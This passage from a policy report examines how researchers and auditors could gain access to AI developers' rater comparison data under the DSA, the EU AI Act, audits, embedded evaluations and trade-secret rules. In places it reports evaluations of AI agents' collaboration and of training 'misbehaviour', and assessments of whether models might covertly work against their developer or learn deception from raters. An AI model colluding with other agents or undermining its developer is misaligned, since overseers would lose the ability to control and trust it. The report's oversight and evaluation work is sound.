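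A researcher seeking preference data can't simply copy that lawsuit, which was possible because the company decides on requests under Article 40(12). Requests for preference data fall under Article 40(4), where the regulator decides first, so a researcher whose application fails has a dispute with the regulator rather than with OpenAI. The ruling may still help indirectly, because it interprets the conditions on independence, funding, data protection and necessity, most of which apply to both kinds of access. If a regulator issued a reasoned request and OpenAI refused to comply, the Commission would be responsible for enforcement. It has said that it will monitor companies' compliance with vetted access just as it has enforced access to public data.

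## Access through voluntary programmes, audits and other laws

Where the DSA doesn't apply, outsiders depend on a developer's consent or on a government that demands records for its own use. Anthropic, for example, can choose whether to give a researcher access or hire an auditor. Consent or a government demand could also give outsiders access to OpenAI records unrelated to ChatGPT's search service.

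| Route | Who decides | Who may look | What they could learn about raters | Who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher programme | The developer | Researchers it accepts | Almost nothing | The developer |
| Contracted evaluation or audit | The developer and the evaluator | The evaluator's staff | Whatever the contract specifies, which has rarely included training data | Either party |
| Embedded evaluation, by outsiders working inside the company | The developer and the evaluator | Staff the two sides agree on | Possibly a good deal, though the reported terms don't mention raters | Either party |
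| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission and experts it appoints | Descriptions of the data, and possibly the records | Nobody, without risking a fine |
| California's AB 2013 | The state legislature | Anyone | A summary of the datasets | No developer the law covers |
| China's rules on generative AI | Chinese regulators | The same regulators | Rater instructions, and possibly the records | No provider the rules cover |

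### Programmes for outside researchers

Most of the developers' programmes for outside researchers that Mozilla mapped in 2024 offered use of a model rather than its data. Using a model, like studying public data from a chatbot's interface, can help researchers find out how often the chatbot is wrong, but not which answers raters approved.

Anthropic has since gone further with a pilot on real conversations. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, the company worked with Stanford's SALT Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The universities' samples came from the Claude chatbot and METR's from Claude Code, a programming tool. All the conversations were from consumer accounts, and none of the researchers received raw transcripts.

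The pilot suggests that the amount of data needn't be an obstacle, since each sample was nearly 200 times larger than the 1,300 comparisons that a study of raters might need. The ban on raw transcripts would be a serious obstacle, because an expert can't check an answer without reading it. The conversations also came from users, so they contain no choices by paid raters to check.

### What evaluators usually receive

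Developers give more access to organisations that test their models under contract or formal agreement. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The agreements covered joint safety research as well as testing, but they promised access only to models.

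In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI described third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) that provide evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

METR (2026) lists what it received for one typical evaluation, its June test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without the usual safety restrictions, the model's unedited reasoning, a set-up guide and updated answers to a questionnaire. The list contains no training data. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

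This access suits the questions that evaluators have mostly asked, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack, but it includes no record of raters' choices.

### Audit levels that include training data

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to check companies' safety claims, much as accountants check financial statements. It divides audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors get more access and take less on trust.

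| Level | Length | Access to information about training | Rough cost | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's statements about its training process | $300,000 to $600,000 | Immediately |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and testing logs, and subsets of the training data | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
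| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and the training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The training data, with logs that reveal tampering | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

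An auditor could measure an approved-but-wrong rate at AAL-2, but only with a carefully worded contract, which should name comparison data, rater instructions and rater logs. "Training logs" ordinarily means the computer's record of a training run, which doesn't show how long a rater spent on a question. "Subsets of training data" could mean the final training set, from which the vendor has already removed the rejected work. Brundage and colleagues list many things an auditor might ask to see, from model weights to board minutes. They don't name any of the three items above, though they say the list isn't exhaustive.

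The subject fits their scheme, because their four categories of risk include unintended behaviour and they give false medical information as an example of a failure that developers need to prevent. The added cost would also be affordable, since paying experts $117,000 to check 1,300 comparisons would add about 12 per cent to the cost of a $1 million audit.

An auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. In a study of raters, the auditor can rely much less on the first assumption by sampling at random from a full list of records. The second is harder to avoid because the company supplies the list. Access to records held by a vendor is also limited. The list of access types includes inquiries to external parties about the existence and extent of their work, which would let an auditor ask the vendor what records it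 keeps but wouldn't oblige the vendor to hand them over.

Brundage and colleagues argue that if a company refuses an auditor access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. A developer that withheld its rater logs would then receive a worse report. This would give auditors an advantage over academics, who usually have no report in which to record a refusal.

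*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower scheme, with three access levels for testing dangerous capabilities. It treats access to the model, information about the model and the time allowed as separate elements.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator learns which topics and sources the developer excluded from training and which subjects its fine-tuning covered. Level 2 gives deeper access to the model but no more information about the training data. The evaluator gets a detailed breakdown of the datasets and an account of how the developer assembled them only at Level 3. The fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe includes information about "human data contractors", examples from fine-tuning datasets and controlled querying of datasets. That is fairly close to what researchers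 studying raters need, although knowing which contractors a developer used is much less useful than seeing their logs.

Level 2 requires no more disclosure about training data than Level 1, because Charnock and colleagues based Level 2 on the best current practice and found no frontier company that appeared to have disclosed more. They think the risks of a somewhat fuller disclosure are manageable, however. A promise of "Level 2 access" therefore doesn't indicate progress on access to comparison data.

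Short deadlines could limit outside evaluators as much as restricted access. An EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even in 20 business days, the 1,300 hours of expert checking for a study of raters would take eight or nine people working eight hours a day. It would be easier to let the evaluator keep working on the sample after model testing ends.

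### METR's access to OpenAI's logs

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026, examines the conduct of OpenAI's AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. It describes the terms of METR's access in unusual detail. The logs METR examined recorded the work of AI agents rather than human raters, but they were confidential, very large and potentially embarrassing, as rater logs might be.

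Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

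The investigators' first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's search for signs of the events in question. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, from a simpler search meant to catch every agent that had used a particular message board. METR says the return visits led it to expand and revise its report significantly. A researcher studying raters should expect the same limits if the developer offers only the comparisons it considers relevant, and should ask for the first agreement to include a return visit.

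METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's model to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version. METR could say where redactions affected its account, and reported that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

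METR also acknowledges that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Such pressure is harder to see than redaction, and an academic who needs a second dataset from the same developer would face something similar.

The largest gap for this report's purposes is that none of the seven questions the two sides agreed on covered how the behaviour had arisen in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have explained some of what METR saw, but METR couldn't pursue this. Outsiders read over a thousand confidential transcripts but couldn't tell whether the model's training had rewarded the behaviour.

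The arrangement was at least quick. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions on 29 July, and METR published on 26 August. By contrast, nobody had yet obtained internal data through the DSA by mid-September.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. The companies have carried out their pledges differently.

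Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems in October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public.

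The reported exclusions don't include rater data. Users' votes on Claude's answers are probably customer data, so METR is unlikely to see them. Comparisons by paid contractors aren't customer data, and METR's staff may be able to see them if Anthropic's risk teams can. METR would also have a reason to look at them, since Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on the contractors' exchanges. But a review of that risk wouldn't produce an approved-but-wrong rate unless METR also checked the answers for ordinary errors.

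METR has the highest of three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrowly defined work and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. A university team that had not worked with Anthropic before would probably also start in the lowest tier, and would need the company's permission to publish a high error rate.

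OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", along with source code, versions of the model from different points in training, and discussions with staff. What each organisation gets depends on its assignment:

| Organisation | Assignment | Closest it comes to comparison data |
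|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developer | "Relevant training data" and records of changes to training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of the model's output during training |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Test results and data on model behaviour |
| Goodfire | Monitoring training by studying the model's internal activity | None described |

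Apollo's assignment is the most promising. Apollo will assess, among other claims, the claim that training didn't give the model an incentive to undermine its developer. If raters or a reward model had favoured deceptive answers, the comparison data could show it, so Apollo has good grounds to ask for that data. In its description, OpenAI doesn't say whether "relevant training data" includes raters' choices, their instructions or the time they spent. Apollo's six-person team will be at OpenAI for four months. Two full-time experts could check about 1,300 comparisons in that time, but nothing in the assignment calls for this work.

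The publication rules would also affect a study of raters. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction limits its conclusions. It can publish what it learned from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's remark that managers had told raters to favour long answers would therefore need support from the dated instructions.

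thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short pilots, the assessors have no access to the company's internal messaging, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the announcement as a retreat from the pledge. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, OpenAI said it had dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, evaluators depend on employees to tell them which records exist, and employees who fear dismissal may say less.

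Funding and control over publication remain contentious at both companies. Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, for its evaluation work, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funds. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that evaluators have published an open letter against such commercial ties. A contract described in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

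The same article reports that developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would help protect trade secrets but make it harder for one team to measure OpenAI's and Anthropic's raters by the same standard.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models directly, so unlike the DSA, it can apply to a developer that has no very large online service. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned them. For models that pose a systemic risk, it must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, where these apply.

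A developer could probably meet these duties by describing its comparison data without handing over any. It might state that it bought five million comparisons from two vendors and removed those on which raters disagreed. That would be useful background for a researcher, but only regulators receive the full documentation, while the public gets a summary of the content used for training.

Article 91 goes further and lets the Commission request any additional information it needs to assess a developer's compliance. If a developer claimed that human feedback made its health answers safe, the Commission could plausibly ask for a sample of the comparisons behind the claim. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Because Article 92 concerns access to the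 model, Article 91 looks like the better basis for requesting rater logs. A developer that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Researchers cannot apply for data under either article. An academic might see some data if the Commission appointed them as an expert, or if they sat on the scientific panel that advises it, which can ask the Commission to request information. But they would be working on the Commission's question, and confidentiality rules would limit what they could publish.

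The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, may give outside evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues read the code as requiring signatories to give evaluation teams the training data, test sets and earlier results that are appropriate to the risk and the method of evaluation, though they acknowledge that it is open to interpretation. An evaluator studying whether a model misleads people could argue that comparison data are appropriate, because the raters' choices may have taught the model to do so. The developer chooses the evaluator, however, so this provision does not help researchers who have not been invited.

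### Laws in California and China

California's AB 2013 is the only one of these laws written to inform the public directly. It counts fine-tuning as training, so it should cover comparison data. Developers must also describe the types of label in any labelled dataset, but for a preference dataset they could comply by writing that the labels record which of two answers a person preferred. The law requires only a high-level summary, so it doesn't give anyone access to the comparisons, the instructions or the logs. The AI company xAI has challenged this requirement in court.

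Two California bills from 2025 concern auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, which could use the certificate as a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would give auditors a right to comparison data. SB 813 might still lead to access indirectly if a certifying organisation refused to certify developers that withheld their rater records. AB 1405 could help developers and researchers find a reputable auditor.

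China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, come closest to covering rater instructions. Article 8 requires providers to write clear labelling rules, train the people who apply them and check a sample of the labels for accuracy. Under Article 19, regulators inspecting a provider can require it to explain its labelling rules and the source, scale and types of its training data. The provider must also give regulators the necessary technical and data support, which could include the raters' comparisons.

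Those accuracy checks should produce a figure close to the one outside researchers want, although a provider may count a label as accurate because it follows the rules rather than because the preferred answer is true. The measures give researchers no access, and regulators must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they are of little use for studying a developer that offers none there.

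### Whether an independent body should control access

Developers choose which researchers get access under all the voluntary routes. The AI Act and the Chinese measures let the state decide what information to request, but the state does not share most of what it receives. An independent access body could instead select researchers, draw the samples and settle disputes over redactions.

In 2022, a working group of the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, proposed an independent intermediary between online platforms and researchers who study social media. A similar body for preference data could draw comparisons at random from several developers' records and have the same experts check them all. This would allow error rates to be compared across developers, which an evaluator with access to only one developer's records can't do.

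Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the non-profit organisation that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues also want independent mediators to resolve access disputes quickly and, at the higher levels, someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. These measures would make paid auditors more trustworthy, but academics would still have no way to apply for data.

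Brundage and colleagues also set out the case for relying on private auditors rather than government inspectors. Private organisations can pay higher salaries and expand more easily, and spreading authority among them reduces the risk of politically motivated investigations. Reviewers chosen by a developer can still criticise it. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR publicly concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Evaluators are also used to handling confidential information. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality and limits who on its staff knows what.

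The argument for relying on regulators is that a developer can decline or end an audit but can't lawfully ignore the Commission. A regulator can also ask every developer the same question. However, the AI Act gives the Commission its powers to check compliance and investigate systemic risks, so ordinary factual errors by raters may never become a priority. A regulator that found a high error rate also might not publish it.

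Developers could refuse to work with an independent body unless a law required them to, and those with the worst records would have the most reason to refuse. The body would also need funding from sources other than the developers and the right to obtain logs from vendors. Setting it up could take years. An evaluator already working inside a developer could measure an approved-but-wrong rate much sooner, if its contract explicitly covered that question and the rater logs. The stronger argument for an independent body is that it would let researchers with no existing relationship with a developer repeat the measurement there and at its competitors.

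## Protecting trade secrets and confidential instructions

A developer that wants to refuse a researcher access will probably say its rater records are trade secrets, whichever route the researcher takes. The objection is often partly right, since a large private set of comparisons is expensive to make and would help a competitor. But it is much stronger for some records than for others, and under the DSA even a genuine trade secret doesn't automatically justify refusing a request.

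### What counts as a trade secret

EU Directive 2016/943 sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it and can't easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A collection can meet the first condition as a whole even if some of its parts are public.

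The main US federal trade secret law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, has a similar test. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Marking a document "confidential" is not enough by itself to meet either test.

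The table applies these tests to four kinds of record. The verdicts are reasoned guesses and not court rulings.

| Records | Likely to be a trade secret? | What a rival would gain | How the value fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of comparisons | Yes, if unpublished | Training data it would otherwise have to buy | Fast, because the answers come from a model that the developer soon replaces |
| Rater instructions | Usually, for current versions | The developer's priorities, hard cases and known weaknesses | Over a few model versions, though general principles last longer |
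| Quality rules | Only the specifics, such as hidden test questions and rejection thresholds | A cheaper way to find reliable raters | Slowly, because vendors can reuse them for other projects |
| Vendor names | Seldom | Hints about the developer's plans, and a chance to hire the same raters | As soon as the press or the vendor reveals them |

A sample for research is worth far less to a rival than the full set. If raters spent 70 seconds on each comparison, as in the well-water example, 1,300 comparisons would take them about 25 hours. At $90 an hour, the most Meta paid for Community Alignment, the work would cost about $2,300, not counting the prompts and the vendor's margin. A sample of that size is also too small to be much use in training. In the experiment on random subsets of an open dataset, sycophancy took at least 75,000 comparisons to reach its full level. A rival couldn't buy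 access to the developer's own prompts or to answers from an unreleased model, so a developer has a better case for protecting those than the raters' choices.

Whether instructions are still secret is harder to assess, because thousands of raters may have read them. Sharing them with raters doesn't end their legal protection if the raters agreed to keep them confidential, but publishing them does. OpenAI published its 2022 InstructGPT instructions, so it can't make them secret again by deleting them. Well-known quality methods, such as taking a majority vote or hiding test questions among real ones, aren't secret either, although the test questions themselves can be.

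A developer might also argue that how often its raters approve wrong answers is a trade secret, since competitors could use a high figure to win customers. If regulators accepted this, researchers could study raters but could never report that the raters had performed badly. The argument fits poorly with the DSA, which requires vetted researchers to publish their results free of charge.

### How a company can object under the DSA

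Under Article 40(5) of the DSA, a company has 15 days after receiving a reasoned request to ask the regulator to amend it. The company can do this if it doesn't have access to the data, or if giving access would cause significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in "the protection of confidential information, in particular trade secrets".

The second ground covers more information than the trade-secret test, since a vendor's name or a contract price could be confidential without being a trade secret. But a company that proves it has a trade secret must still show that giving a vetted researcher access would create a significant vulnerability.

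Under Article 12 of the delegated regulation, the regulator must consider whether the company has substantiated the vulnerability it claims, how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions of access would reduce it. The European Commission explains in a recital that commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access, for example by adding security or confidentiality requirements, but not a ground for automatic refusal. So a developer's objection to handing over a copy of its rater instructions is not, on its own, a reason to stop a researcher from reading them in a secure room.

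Article 40(6) requires a company that wants a data request amended to propose other means of access, or other data that are "appropriate and sufficient for the purpose of the request", so it can't simply refuse. If it disagrees with the regulator's decision on the amendment, it can ask for mediation.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days from receiving the request |
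| Regulator decides | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The two sides choose a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days at most |

A dispute that used all of this time would last about four months. The regulator can shorten it by declining mediation. If mediation goes ahead, the regulator can invite the researcher to take part. The company pays the mediator, and either side can end mediation early on request. If they reach no agreement, the regulator's decision stands, though either side can go to court at any point.

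Under these rules, a company can delay access to some extent but can do little to prevent it if the regulator is firm. Nobody knows how firm regulators will be, because they had not approved any researchers by mid-September 2026.

### A dispute over logs and instructions

Suppose a regulator orders a chatbot developer to give a researcher 1,300 comparisons of health answers, along with the rater logs and the instructions. On the fourteenth day, the developer asks the regulator to amend the order. It says that its vendor holds the logs, that the vendor's contract forbids disclosure and that the instructions are a trade secret. It offers the comparisons, the average time raters spent and a two-page summary of the instructions.

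The objection based on the contract's secrecy clause is the weakest of these. Two companies can't remove a legal duty to disclose by agreeing to secrecy, and confidentiality agreements commonly exempt disclosures that the law requires. Under Directive 2016/943, disclosing a trade secret is also lawful where EU law requires it. The clause might still justify stricter conditions of access, especially if the logs reveal how the vendor's software works.

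Who holds the logs matters more. The developer could argue that it bought finished comparisons from a vendor and never received the timing data or quality checks. The researcher could reply that a customer who pays for accepted work needs some way to audit it, and that the developer can ask the vendor for any records it lacks. The regulator can settle much of this by reading the vendor contract.

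| What the regulator finds | What it could order | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has a right to obtain the logs | Full access, perhaps on a later date | Some time |
| The vendor has the logs and the developer has no right to them | The comparisons, plus any logs the vendor agrees to supply | Possibly the times, quality checks and rejected work |
| Nobody recorded the times, or the vendor deleted them | The comparisons and whatever else survives | Any study of time pressure |

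Even in the worst case, the researcher could calculate an approved-but-wrong rate from the comparisons. But its margin of error would be unreliable without pseudonymous rater numbers, so the regulator should press for those even if it gives up on the rest of the log.

The second row of the table gives developers an incentive to leave logs with their vendors. The delegated regulation doesn't directly remedy this, because Article 40 doesn't cover vendors. Researchers and auditors could ask developers to include a clause in new vendor contracts that lets the developer obtain the logs for a lawful request and requires the vendor to keep them for, say, two years. A developer that refused would find it harder to claim later that its lack of access was unintentional.

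The developer has a reasonable case for keeping its rater instructions confidential. They might describe weaknesses its engineers haven't fixed, features it hasn't announced, or the exact point at which raters should prefer a refusal. A researcher who reads them could later join a competitor. The researcher could answer that the instructions serve as a codebook under Article 15 of the delegated regulation, and that the study needs only the versions and passages that applied to health answers.

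A sensible order would let the researcher read those passages, including the worked examples, in a secure processing environment. The developer could remove hidden test questions and material on unreleased products if it marked each cut. The regulator would have good grounds to reject the two-page summary as insufficient, because it leaves out the examples and corrections that may have taught raters to prefer a reassuring answer. The average time is also insufficient, because it can't show whether raters made more mistakes when they hurried.

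### Google's public guidelines and private scores

Since 2015, Google has published the full Search Quality Rater Guidelines, the instructions it gives to contractors who judge its search results. The document is more than 150 pages long, and Google still revises it. It explains how to judge whether a page is trustworthy and whether a result meets the searcher's needs. Google says that a rater's score doesn't directly change a page's position.

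Human raters' scores are important to Google's ranking systems. Trial slides from the US Department of Justice (2023) list several systems that Google trained or fine-tuned on rating data, including RankEmbedBERT, which was also trained on documents, queries and click logs. According to interview notes the department published, Google engineers build most ranking signals by fitting a formula to data such as page content, users' clicks and raters' labels. Google has published what it tells its raters to value but kept their scores private. A chatbot developer could likewise publish its instructions to raters and keep the records that cost the most to produce private.

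Google stayed dominant in search after it published the guidelines, but this is only weak evidence that publication is harmless. In the government's successful antitrust case against Google, the court found that the company had kept its monopoly through exclusive contracts, which brought it far more queries than its rivals. A company with that advantage could reveal its instructions with little risk, but a smaller chatbot developer might lose more by doing so.

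The remedies in that case went much further than publishing guidelines, because they were meant to help rivals. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) ordered Google to give qualified competitors the "user-side data" behind RankEmbed at least twice, at marginal cost. Google must also describe each dataset, how it drew the sample and what it did to protect privacy. It doesn't have to disclose trade secrets such as algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

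Human ratings probably fall outside the order. Google trained RankEmbed on raters' scores and 70 days of search logs, according to PPC Land's *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*. But the judgment defines user-side data as data that a search engine can obtain from users' devices by automated means, and scores that contractors assign under written guidelines don't fit that description well.

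The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that the court ordered Google to share data to take away the scale it had gained through illegal contracts. Those contracts brought in users, while Google paid for its ratings separately, so leaving the ratings out is consistent with that purpose and doesn't show that the court thought them too secret to share. A chatbot developer who cited the order to argue that courts treat ratings as more sensitive than clicks would be reading too much into it.

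The conditions are a useful model for researcher access. Competitors must meet security standards, accept regular audits and renew their certification every year. Their licence limits the data to use in competing search and AI products, and they can't sell or pass on the datasets without permission. The judge had serious concerns about unrestricted use, because the data could still identify people after privacy safeguards, but he restricted rivals rather than excluding them. If a court can trust Google's direct competitors with such data under a licence, a regulator should find it easier to trust academics with 1,300 comparisons. However, the court had already found that Google broke the law, and no one has made such a finding about a developer's rater records.

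The order hasn't yet produced evidence of harm. In May 2026 the judge declined to suspend the sharing while Google appealed, partly because nobody had "any concrete point of reference for the harms" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google can ask again once a competitor is ready to receive data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). At a hearing on 30 October the judge was worried about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). Both sides had asked the appeals court for a hearing as early as 9 December, but the court had still set no date when the US Department of Justice filed its brief on 21 October (*Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States*, 2026, cover).

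### xAI's challenge in California

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has made the broadest claim that disclosing facts about training data does harm. On 29 December 2025 it sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. Its datasets and the way it uses them are "valuable precisely because they are not public", xAI argued, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion the company said that the law "hands competitors a roadmap", as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports.

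xAI argues that California's AI training data law takes its property without compensation by destroying its trade secrets, is too vague, and violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish a summary. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. The property claim failed at that stage because it was too abstract to show that the information xAI would have to disclose consisted of trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

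Whitmer and Rashkovich, both critics of the suit, compare the summary to an ingredient label. They point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (2026) that the law doesn't require companies to reveal code, model weights or trade secrets. They aren't neutral, since Rashkovich works for an organisation that filed a brief against xAI, but the judge's difficulty with the property claim gives them some support. A company that says a summary would expose its secrets should be able to name one that the summary would contain.

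That ruling is a weaker precedent for comparisons and rater logs, which are far more detailed than anything AB 2013 requires. A developer could easily identify particular prompts or test questions that a rival would want. But AB 2013 makes companies publish to everyone, whereas a vetted researcher would see the records under restrictions. The requirement to give specifics still carries over, and the DSA imposes it too by requiring regulators to check that a company has substantiated its objection.

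xAI appealed, and the judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November 2026, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They referred to recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

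The free-speech argument could have the widest effect. The lower court applied an intermediate test, which requires a state to have a valid interest in the information. If the appeals court adopts the strictest test and finds that AB 2013 fails it, nearly any US disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Such a ruling wouldn't affect the DSA, but it could discourage US states from writing laws on rater data. A law that let researchers inspect records without making the company publish anything might raise a weaker objection.

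### Instructions that vendors left open

Some rater instructions have become public by accident. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale AI, one of the largest vendors, had kept project documents for Google, Meta and xAI in online files that anyone with the link could open. Reporters read thousands of pages, including instruction manuals that Google had marked confidential. Some of the manuals described what Google thought was wrong with its chatbot and how raters should help fix it. Scale said it was investigating and had turned off public sharing. The following month Business Insider reported that Surge AI, a competing vendor, had left open a list of websites that raters working on Anthropic's models could and couldn't use.

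These cases confirm that instructions can reveal a model's weaknesses. They also make it harder for the companies to claim they took reasonable steps to protect those documents, although a court might accept that a company did its part as a customer and the vendor failed. A developer that lets thousands of raters open its instructions through an unprotected link has a weak argument to a regulator against letting an academic read them on a monitored computer.

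The reports didn't identify a competitor that had used the documents, so they don't measure the damage. Any effect on Scale's business would be hard to isolate, because Meta bought nearly half of the company in the same month. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because of the purchase. That reaction is better evidence of commercial value than the leak, because Google was apparently willing to change vendors to keep a rival from learning about its work. It also suggests that developers have most reason to fear competitors. Meta trains competing models and could have acted immediately on what it learned, unlike a university team studying health answers.

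### Whether people could game the instructions

Another worry is that people would exploit published instructions even if no rival copied them. In the Google appeal, court papers opposing the disclosures state that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals*. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate websites, and if they could see Google's spam scores, they could choose the sites that Google trusts most.

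Chatbots have similar weak points. A website owner who knew which signs of authority raters rewarded could add them to a misleading page, in the hope that a chatbot with web search would repeat its claims. Someone seeking dangerous information could look for requests just short of the point where raters prefer a refusal. Raters who knew which questions were hidden tests could take care over those and rush the rest.

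The argument that disclosure helps spammers is strongest for scores and detection methods, because an attacker can learn from them exactly what has worked. Instructions mostly describe the result a company wants, and Google loses nothing if a website owner reads that pages should be accurate and makes them more accurate. Instructions are riskier when they name an outward sign of quality that is easy to fake, such as an author's biography. Google has evidently decided that this risk is worth taking, since it has kept its guidelines public for over a decade.

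Secrecy also prevents outsiders from spotting bad instructions. If a developer told raters to prefer "complete" answers without telling them to check the facts, a doctor or a chemist might see the danger to someone asking about well water long before the developer did. A reasonable compromise is to publish the general principles and share the test questions, detection rules and detailed refusal limits only with vetted researchers. The risk of gaming is a weak reason to deny those researchers access, since attackers can't learn from instructions that the researchers keep confidential.

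### Tools for protecting secrets, from mildest to strictest

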